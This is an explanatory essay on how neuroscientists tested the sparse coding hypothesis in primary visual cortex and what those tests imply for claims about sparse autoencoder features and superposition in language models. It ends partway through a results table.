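# How neuroscientists tested sparse coding in cortex, and what the tests ask of claims about sparse features in language models

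## The sparse coding hypothesis and its counterpart in language models

Sparse coding represents each input as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set. In neuroscience, the term also refers to the hypothesis that the cerebral cortex represents sights and sounds this way, with a few active nerve cells out of many. Neuroscientists have tested the hypothesis since 1996, largely in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI systems, have since made a similar proposal about language models, the systems behind chatbots. They propose that a model's internal activity, which looks like numbers with no obvious pattern, can be separated into parts, with only a few active at a time and each standing for one thing.

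### Barlow's argument from economy

The case for such a code began with Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge. Sensory messages are redundant because an animal could predict much of their content from past experience. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between sense organ and cortex recode these messages so that common ones need few nerve impulses and rare ones need many, with little loss of information. In the simplest example, two fibres enter a relay and two leave it. Each pair of fibres can carry four different messages, so there are 24 reversible codes that match inputs to outputs. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average gives the most common input no impulse and only the rarest input an impulse in both output fibres.

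Sensory cortex contains far more cells than incoming fibres. Barlow's formula for the capacity of a nerve pathway implies that a larger set of cells can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that a very few cells, perhaps a single one, might represent the whole of an animal's sensory experience at any instant. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he made a milder version of this idea one of five "dogmas" about perception: the sensory system achieves as complete a representation as possible with the fewest active cells.

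Barlow later gave up part of the argument, conceding in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that the cortex is unlikely to be compressing the signal. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, whereas V1 alone has roughly a billion neurons. The remaining argument was about learning. An animal that needs to learn what predicts food must in effect count how often an event occurs, and the count is unreliable if the cells active for that event are also active for many others. A code with little overlap between events avoids this problem. This explains why a sparse code would be useful to a brain, but it doesn't show that any brain uses one.

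### Olshausen and Field's model

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, turned the idea into an algorithm. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from a conjecture about pictures: a small number of descriptors, out of a large set, is enough to represent any given natural image. Their algorithm searches for the set. For a small patch of a photograph, written as a list of pixel values x, it minimises (leaving out a scaling constant)

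E = ‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a dictionary element, itself a small image pattern, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that element in the patch. The sum Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ is the algorithm's reconstruction of the patch. The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, so minimizing it keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second term penalizes activity. S grows with the size of a coefficient, and the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for S, with similar results. All three penalize concentrated activity less than spread-out activity. For example, the coefficients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but under |a| the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second.

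For each new patch, the minimisation algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the best coefficients. Over many patches, it adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) adds a statistical interpretation of the two terms. The error term corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise in the image, and the penalty corresponds to a prior expectation that each coefficient is usually close to zero.

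Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. Most of the resulting elements were small oriented patterns, similar to the receptive fields of V1 neurons (the patterns of light that drive them). The reconstruction error was 10 percent of the variance of the images. Training also made the coefficients sparser. Their kurtosis, a measure of how sharply values cluster at zero with occasional large exceptions, rose from 7.0 with the initial random dictionary to 20. Kurtosis was positive even with the random dictionary because the penalty suppresses weak coefficients whatever the dictionary contains. Sparse coefficients alone are therefore weak evidence of sparse structure in the photographs, and the better evidence is the increase in kurtosis with training.

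### Why many descriptions fit the same input

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field's dictionary had only 192 elements for patches of 256 pixels, but they had filtered the photographs to weaken the finest detail, which left fewer than 256 dimensions with much content. Lewicki and Sejnowski argued in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that extra elements allow a closer approximation to the statistics of the data.

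An overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than the input has dimensions, can describe the same input exactly in more than one way. Take an input with two dimensions, x = (1, 1), and a dictionary of three elements: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). One exact description uses the first two elements, each with a coefficient of 1. Another uses the diagonal alone, with a coefficient of 1.41. Any weighted average of these two descriptions is also exact, so the error term is zero for all of them and gives no basis for choosing one. Olshausen pictured the overcomplete case as a ridge of equally good solutions, whereas a dictionary without surplus elements has a single peak.

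With S(a) = |a|, the penalty is 2 for the description with two elements and 1.41 for the diagonal, so the minimum uses the diagonal alone. (A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would instead spread the activity over all three elements.) The other two elements each overlap with the input, but they stay inactive because the diagonal already accounts for it. This effect is called explaining away. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field applied this idea to V1. Because a sparse code recruits only the elements that a given input requires, each unit's response departs from that of a simple linear filter. Experimenters can look for this departure and for the competition between units that would produce it.

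### Language models and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back in. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, using hidden units that researchers also call neurons. The term "model neuron" distinguishes these from cortical neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a model neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Training sets the weights that determine this vector, so the input changes only the activation.

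Many neurons in language models appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretation would be simple if every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it stood for one thing.

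The explanation that guided much of the field was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When every feature was active in every input, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, but they interfered with one another.

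A geometric example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Five features can be represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order. When feature 2 is active alone at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and 0.31 along each neighbour's. A threshold at 0.31 removes the two false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, each gives a reading of only 0.19 along its own direction, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. The threshold then leaves only the false reading. Such errors do little harm if the two features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

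### The sparse autoencoder

If a model's features do overlap in this way, sparse coding is an obvious tool for separating them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, review earlier uses of it on language, including a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and colleagues on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. People asked to pick out the word that did not belong in a group succeeded 57 percent of the time when the groups came from the original vectors and 71 percent when they came from sparse versions.

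Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units of its own. These units are its latents. They took a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 model neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity. For a vector of activations x, the latents are

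f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a table of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The objective has the same shape as the one from 1996:

| | Olshausen and Field | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | Pixels of an image patch | Activations inside a language model |
| Objective | ‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ) | ‖x − b − Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |
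| Dictionary elements dᵢ | Image patterns | Directions in the space of activations |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Source of the coefficients | A new search for each input | One pass through fixed weights |

The important difference is in the last row. Olshausen and Field's algorithm compares descriptions of each input before choosing one, whereas a trained SAE only multiplies by W and applies a threshold. With the dictionary of three elements, an input (p, q) with both numbers positive has many exact descriptions. The one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients gives the diagonal a coefficient of 1.41 times the smaller of p and q, and uses one other element for any remainder. A single weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot compute the smaller of two numbers, so an SAE with those three latents can only approximate this sparse code.

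Bricken and colleagues accepted the weaker encoder because it scales to very large datasets and because they worried that an iterative search might be strong enough to recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is close in design to an MLP layer, so it should have similar power. They left open whether the model is in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

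Most interpretability tools still rely on learned features such as SAE latents, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in words, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). But researchers are again considering model neurons as the units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that model neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that model neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic examples, which came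 from an image model. Meanwhile, Anthropic, whose researchers led the 2022 and 2023 papers, has shifted most of its interpretability work from full decomposition towards nearer-term safety problems, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

### Four claims

People on all sides of this dispute, and of the older one about the cortex, use the word "sparse" for different things. Four claims need separate evidence:

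1. The data have a sparse description.
2. The system's activity is sparse.
3. The system itself computes a sparse code, choosing among rival descriptions.
4. Each unit stands for one thing.

The circle of five directions shows that data can have a sparse description while the network's activity is dense. If only one feature is active at a time, a single element describes each input. But the network stores the five features in only two units, so both units are active for every feature whose direction does not lie along an axis. Similarly, a few oriented patterns may describe a patch of landscape well, even though nearly every pixel of a camera's sensor carries a signal.

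Next, we add five output units to the network, one per direction, each with a threshold of 0.31. A feature at strength 1 activates one unit, so the activity is sparse. But each unit applies its threshold independently of the others. At strength 2, the readings along the neighbouring directions rise to 0.62 and activate two more units, although one element still describes the input exactly. The activity was sparse at strength 1 because the thresholds suited the usual inputs, and the system never compared alternative descriptions of the input.

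If the thresholds are replaced with a search that minimises Olshausen and Field's objective, using |a| as the sparsity penalty and a small λ, the neighbours stay silent at any strength and the system computes a sparse code. But features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same two numbers as feature 2 at strength 0.62. The search selects unit 2 in both cases, because one coefficient of 0.62 has a smaller penalty than two coefficients of 1. When features 1 and 3 are present together, the code with the lowest penalty therefore wrongly identifies them as feature 2.

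Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. Their simplest illustration has one on-off unit and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the unit responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the unit with two meanings. A unit can also have a single meaning without being sparsely active. A camera pixel, for example, represents light at one point and is active almost all the time.

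Whether a neuron represents one thing also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the unrelated subject of the writer of John's Gospel. They found that a model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, but a neuron that never does so could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

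An SAE is a separate system from the language model it is used to study, a complication that recordings from cortex lack. Its latents are sparse because training penalises their activity. If they also reconstruct the model's activations well, that supports the claim that the activations have a sparse description, but testing whether the model's own activity is sparse requires measuring its model neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore sparser by proportion, but a neuron-by-neuron explanation of one of its predictions would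 have to cover many more neurons.

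## Do predicted receptive fields match those in visual cortex?

Sparse coding became a leading account of V1 because Olshausen and Field's algorithm, without data from any animal, learned elements that mostly resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Simple cells are the V1 neurons whose responses come closest to a weighted sum of the light in the image. Like their receptive fields, most of the learned elements were localised (each covered a small part of the image patch), oriented (each matched an edge or bar at a particular angle) and bandpass (each matched detail of a particular scale).

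Earlier learning methods had not produced a full set of fields with all three properties. Principal component analysis, for example, finds directions at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variance as possible, and its components spread across the whole patch. Some of them look oriented, but this does not come from edges in the photographs, because Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking components from scrambled images that contained no edges. The scrambling kept the strength of each spatial frequency but randomised its phase. When given artificial images that combined a few known, overlapping patterns, the sparse coding algorithm recovered those patterns.

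The 1996 comparison with real cells used averages. The learned fields had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and a mean length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar, but noted that several other algorithms might give similar results. Averages also cannot show whether a model produces the same variety of fields as the cortex.

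### The shapes of macaque receptive fields

The usual description of a simple cell's receptive field is a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades away from its centre:

g(x, y) = A exp(−x²/2w² − y²/2h²) cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them. The cosine produces the stripes, with frequency f and phase φ, while w and h set how far the pattern extends in each direction. Multiplying w and h by f gives the field's width and length in wavelengths. These two numbers don't depend on the field's position, angle, overall size or phase, so a single plot can compare the shapes of many cells' receptive fields.

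The width largely determines the number of visible stripes. In a field with a bright central stripe and a width of 0.5, the neighbouring dark stripes peak one standard deviation from the centre, where the envelope still has 61 percent of its full height, so the dark flanks are strong. If the width is 0.1, the cosine does not change sign until 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, where the envelope has fallen to 4 percent. Only one bright region is then visible, and it is a round blob if the length is also 0.1.

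Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, applied this analysis to anaesthetised macaque monkeys. For each cell, Ringach presented a sequence of gratings and estimated the receptive field from the correlation between the gratings and the cell's response. Small eye movements can ruin such a measurement, so Ringach kept only 70 of 107 cells. On the plot of width against length, the cells lay roughly along a single curve, from blobs near the origin to fields with several long stripes.

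Ringach then plotted the predictions of sparse coding and of independent component analysis (ICA), a closely related method for finding components of the input that are as statistically independent as possible. A dictionary element differs slightly from a receptive field, because explaining away makes a unit's response depend on the other elements. The sparse coding predictions therefore came from simulating the mapping experiment on the model as if it were a cell.

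In both theories, most of the predicted fields had more stripes than the recorded ones, and almost none were blobs, which are common in macaque V1. Sparse coding did match the most sharply tuned cells in one detail, since the fields of both tended to have a bright stripe on one side of the centre and a dark stripe on the other.

Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories on this evidence, because their predictions also depend on the choice of photographs, preprocessing, optimisation algorithm and whether the input is still or moving. Nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. Ringach released the measurements as a benchmark, and most later attempts to repair the theory used recordings that Ringach supplied.

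### Three repairs

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, changed the sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so a description may include many weak ones. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every active unit, whatever its coefficient:

E = ½‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + θ × (number of active units)

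If each dictionary element has length 1, activating a unit with coefficient a lowers the first term by at most a²/2. Activation is therefore worthwhile only if |a| exceeds √(2θ), and weaker coefficients become zero. This threshold is about 0.79 at the setting used for the comparison with cortex. In a demonstration with smaller patches, the network used an average of 4.8 of its 192 units per patch.

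Rehn and Sommer fitted Gabor functions to 447 receptive fields from their network, 302 from Olshausen and Field's model and 146 from macaque cells. The older model again produced too narrow a range of edge detectors. The new network produced blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, and when plotted by width and length, its fields largely overlapped those of the cells. It exaggerated the tendency of the cells' fields to be either fully symmetric or fully antisymmetric. Rehn and Sommer attributed the greater variety to the small number of active units, which leaves each unit to represent a small, tightly selected sample of inputs.

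The match is less impressive as a prediction than it looks on the plot, because Rehn and Sommer used the same data from macaque cells to choose θ and to test the model. They tried values of θ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields came closest to the data. They gave the older model the same advantage, so the comparison between the two models is fair.

A further question was whether a cortex could learn such fields at all. In Olshausen and Field's algorithm, the change in element i is proportional to

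aᵢ(x − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ)

The sum runs over all active units, so each synapse would need information about the activity and connections of units across the network. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network called SAILnet that avoids this. Its units accumulate input until they reach a threshold and then fire a spike, and they inhibit one another. Each learning rule uses only what is available at the place of change:

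- A connection from a pixel to a unit changes according to the pixel's value, the unit's activity and the connection's present strength.
- An inhibitory connection changes according to the spikes of the two units it joins.
- A unit's threshold changes according to its own firing rate, which keeps the unit active at a low average rate.

The first of these rules replaces the expression above with aᵢx − aᵢ²dᵢ. The two expressions are identical if unit i is the only active unit, because the sum then contains only aᵢdᵢ. Zylberberg and colleagues proved more generally that the local rule approximates the non-local one, averaged over several images, when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated. Sparseness would therefore be useful in a brain whose synapses lack global information.

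SAILnet had 1,536 units for patches of 256 pixels and represented a patch with about 75 spikes on average. Zylberberg and colleagues plotted 299 of its fields against 116 macaque fields, and the model's points covered the whole region that the cells occupied. The plot excluded the other 134 of the dataset's 250 macaque fields because the Gabor fit did not give a usable result. Coverage is also a weaker criterion than a match between distributions, because a model can produce every observed shape but in very different proportions from those in cortex.

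Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, measured the proportion of one kind of receptive field directly. They also questioned the other models' assumption that the parts of an image add together. When one branch crosses in front of another, it hides the one behind instead of adding to it. Their occlusion model therefore gives each pixel the value of whichever active element has the largest magnitude there. If two active elements have values of 0.8 and 0.5 at a pixel, a linear model predicts 1.3 and the occlusion model predicts 0.8.

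This study was better designed than its predecessors. Bornschein and colleagues trained the occlusion model and a linear counterpart on the same patches, with the same on-off units, and changed only the rule for combining elements. They estimated each model's sparseness from the images instead of setting it by hand. The occlusion model produced a much higher proportion of blob-like, or "globular", fields than the linear model and came closer to the proportions measured in macaques, ferrets and mice. Standard sparse coding, added for comparison, produced the fewest. The gap between the occlusion and linear models persisted in every control, including one that fixed the same sparseness for both. But changing the preprocessing also significantly affected the proportion of globular fields and the shapes of the rest, as Ringach had feared.

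The blobs that counted against sparse coding in 2002 could therefore reflect a strict limit on the number of active units or an adaptation to occlusion. Bornschein and colleagues acknowledged that linear models can also produce many blobs at particular combinations of sparseness and dictionary size. We therefore can't infer which of these conditions holds in V1 from the fact that a model produces blobs.

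### Other learning rules give similar fields

The same problem affects the original match with oriented edges. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared five algorithms on the ten photographs from 1996:

- sparse coding
- ICA
- k-means clustering, which assigns each patch to the nearest of a set of typical patches
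- a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the probability of different inputs
- a sparse autoencoder, an early relative of the networks whose interpretable latents now serve as evidence about language models

All five algorithms learned localised, bandpass fields over a broad range of settings. Saxe and colleagues compared each algorithm's distributions of five properties, such as bandwidth and aspect ratio, with macaque data. All except preferred spatial frequency broadly matched. No algorithm was decisively better, and none reproduced the blob-like fields in the macaque data.

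Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models in their search for good settings, so some might have fit the data by luck. To address this, they applied the same algorithms to hearing and touch. For touch, volunteers in latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, which recorded the points of contact in 1,248 grasps. Settings chosen to fit one sense fit the other two almost as well. The researchers did not conclude that the cortex uses an efficient code, because a learning algorithm could describe how receptive fields develop even if the resulting code were inefficient.

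All five algorithms learn sparse representations of some kind, so their agreement leaves open the possibility that sparseness is the common cause. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, traced the agreement to something simpler. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the joint activity of the cells at its two ends. For a unit with input x and weights w, their general rule is

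Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

where f is some nonlinear function and a separate mechanism keeps the weights from growing without limit. Brito and Gerstner showed that sparse coding with one unit is a special case, in which the sparsity penalty determines f. ICA and an older model of synaptic change, the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro (BCM) rule, are special cases too.

The rule moves the weights towards a maximum of the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f. Suppose f(u) = u³, so that F(u) = u⁴/4, and preprocessing has given the input a variance of 1 in every direction. If the inputs have Gaussian values along a direction, the average of F is 0.75. If the values are Laplacian, which means they are usually near zero but occasionally large, the average is 1.5, so the rule favours that direction. Localised oriented patterns in natural images have this second kind of distribution. If f(u) = u instead, the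 average is 0.5 in every direction, so the rule does not favour any of them.

Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions, and all but the linear function and two symmetric ones produced localised oriented fields. Reversing the sign of the other seven produced random-looking patterns. In networks of many units, the variety of shapes depended less on the choice of function than on network size and image preprocessing.

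This result weakens the match as evidence that V1 computes a sparse code. A single unit has no other units to compete with, so it cannot take part in explaining away, yet it still learns an oriented field from photographs. Sparseness is still part of the explanation, because the successful learning rules pick out patterns that are rarely strong. But this sparseness is a property of natural images, and Brito and Gerstner found that localised fields can develop even when the network's activity is not sparse. The match is therefore better evidence that photographs have a sparse description than that V1 computes one.

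Two other models produced similar fields from different starting points. In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012) objected that Olshausen and Field's rule needs an error signal, which would require the brain to hold an accurate copy of the image for comparison. They used the BCM rule, which doesn't. With that rule alone, the model's 256 units mostly preferred the same few patterns. When they divided each unit's response by a measure of the whole network's activity, as appears to happen in V1, the fields became varied and resembled those of simple cells. This worked only if the two constants in the division were similar in size.

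In *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with a penalty on similarity between different units' receptive fields, but no penalty on activity. The similarity penalty made the machine's responses about as sparse as those of one trained explicitly for sparseness, and its fields were broadly similar to Ringach's.

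### Animals reared with abnormal visual input

A model can fit normal adult cells for many reasons. Experiments on kittens offer a harder test, because unusual visual experience early in life changes V1 in specific ways. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, simulated six kinds of unusual experience. They cut patches from stereo photographs, one for each eye, and altered them to imitate what the animals had seen. To imitate a covered eye, for instance, they blurred that eye's patches until almost no contrast remained. They then trained three models on the altered patches: ICA, k-means clustering and a product of experts, which multiplies many simple probability distributions, one for each unit. The table gives results for the product of experts.

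| Visual experience | Recordings from cats | Product-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes at one angle | Cortical area for that angle rose by about 60 percent in one study; 3 to 6 times over-represented in others | More units preferred that angle |
| Horizontal stripes for one eye, vertical for the other | Cells responding to both eyes fell from 85 percent to 25–35 percent in one study | Units responding to one eye rose from 17 to 31 percent |
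| One eye covered | 1 of 84 cells responded to that eye in one study | No unit responded more strongly to that eye |
| Eyes covered in alternation | 91 percent of cells responded to one eye in one study, 55 percent in another | 89 percent of units responded to one eye |
| One eye covered, with some normal vision | Over 30 minutes a day of normal vision preserved coverage of both eyes | 10 percent normal input restored many responses; 40 percent restored equal coverage |
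| Squint | About 80 percent of cells responded to one eye | 2 percent of units were in the most evenly binocular category |

The direction of change matched that in the animals in every condition, though the effect of different stripes in the two eyes was weaker. This is better evidence than another match with normal cells, because the algorithms existed before anyone applied them to these cases. Saxe and colleagues ran a similar test on images filtered to imitate goggles that limited kittens to one orientation. All five of their algorithms produced too many units tuned to that orientation, as happened in the kittens.

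But the competing models again gave similar results, differing in quality only in the fifth condition, where ICA recovered less well, perhaps because it had half as many units. Hunt and colleagues concluded that the experimental data were too limited to support strong claims about which model fits better. Every model in the study was a form of sparse learning, so the results do not show that a model without sparseness would have failed. They do support the claim that receptive fields adapt to the statistics of early visual input.

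Experience cannot fully explain receptive field structure either, because some of it exists before the eyes open and in animals reared in the dark. Hunt and colleagues also had to leave 10 percent of the images unaltered in both striped conditions, since earlier work had found that oriented fields otherwise collapse. They suggested that these unaltered images might stand in for structure present before the eyes open, but said that establishing this would take further work.

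They also proposed an experiment with a less familiar outcome, in which animals would grow up seeing mainly "sparse noise". Each pixel in this noise varies independently and is usually near the average but occasionally extreme. The models predict tiny receptive fields, mostly without orientation, even if half of the input consists of natural scenes. Gaussian noise, which has fewer extreme values, should have much less effect. The experiment would test whether development depends on the sparseness of the input, but it probably would not separate sparse coding from the Hebbian rules of Brito and Gerstner. Those rules also find the directions with the most extreme values, which in sparse noise are the individual pixels.

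One of these models, ICA, makes two errors that are visible only when its receptive fields are compared with those in V1 across both eyes. Cells in V1 can prefer slightly different positions or phases in the two eyes, which helps the brain judge depth. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (Hunter and Hibbard, 2016) describes the fields that ICA learns from pairs of images, one for each eye. These fields look plausible, and the position and phase offsets each cover a wide range. But the combined offset is restricted to whole and half multiples of the field's wavelength, and recordings from mammals do not show this restriction. ICA also produces too many fields in which the pattern for one eye is the reverse of the pattern for the other.

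This work led to a stricter standard than the resemblance reported in 1996. A model should reproduce the whole distribution of receptive fields, including those that do not look like edge detectors. Rival models should learn from the same images, preprocessed in the same way. The model should then predict a case that played no part in its design or tuning, preferably one where its rivals predict something else. Bornschein and colleagues came closest to meeting the first two requirements, but they set out to explain blob-like receptive fields that were already known. Hunt and colleagues tested their models on new cases, but the models made nearly the same predictions as one another.

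## Do interpretable latents show what the language model computes?

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models produce many latents that people can interpret, such as one for DNA sequences and another for legal terms. These latents are the counterpart of the edge-like receptive fields in models of V1, which emerge under many learning rules because photographs contain edges. Interpretable latents might likewise come from the text, or from how researchers train the autoencoder, and tell us little about what the language model has learned. Researchers test this by running the same analysis on null models, which are comparison systems that lack the property in question.

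### How researchers score a latent

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers leave most of the reading to language models. One model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. There are three common versions of the prediction task:

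- **Simulation:** the model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** the model picks out the passages that contain an activating token.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most recent studies use detection or fuzzing. They often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a true example above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

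A low score may mean either that the latent has no clear meaning or that the description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, makes this criticism and proposes measures that don't need a description. A high score shows that a short description predicts which text activates the latent, but the test doesn't measure what the language model does with those activations. A latent that responded to every occurrence of the word "small" would score well even if the model never used it.

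### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the usual analysis to language models that had learned nothing. They used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training began
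- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, which kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- a model randomised in the same way except for its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- a control with trained weights, in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. These SAEs kept only the 32 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

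In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The larger gap in small models may explain why Bricken and colleagues earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

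The latents themselves were less alike than their scores. Many latents from random models responded to a single token. One of them responded to "Christian" both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a passage about Christian leaders. Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness by the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token v. H is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high score. These latents responded to many different tokens, and a description still captured what the tokens had in common.

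Heap and colleagues offered two explanations for the high scores of random models. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that the activations are x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary changes from D to WD but the coefficients don't, so the output has as sparse a description as the input. The other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. To test it, the researchers fed artificial data into a small MLP with random weights and trained SAEs on its input and output. Data built from a few active features had a much sparser description than Gaussian noise at the input, but the difference had almost disappeared at the output, so the MLP appeared to have made even noise look sparse.

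The experiments partly supported each explanation, and Heap and colleagues did not settle which matters more in language models. The control suggests that sparse-looking activations are not enough for readable latents. The control's latents were unreadable even though its layers were fully trained, apparently because no token had a consistent vector for a latent to detect.

### Dictionaries with random elements

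A random language model tests whether readable latents depend on what the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they depend on what the SAE has learned. They kept the trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and restricted the SAE in one of three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary elements keep their random starting directions, while the encoder weights, which determine what activates each latent, learn as usual.
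- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary elements can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and dictionary elements learn.

Each latent's score measures how well a model sorted 100 passages into those that activated the latent and those that did not. Half of the passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and those with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. The table gives other results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, and editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

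| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
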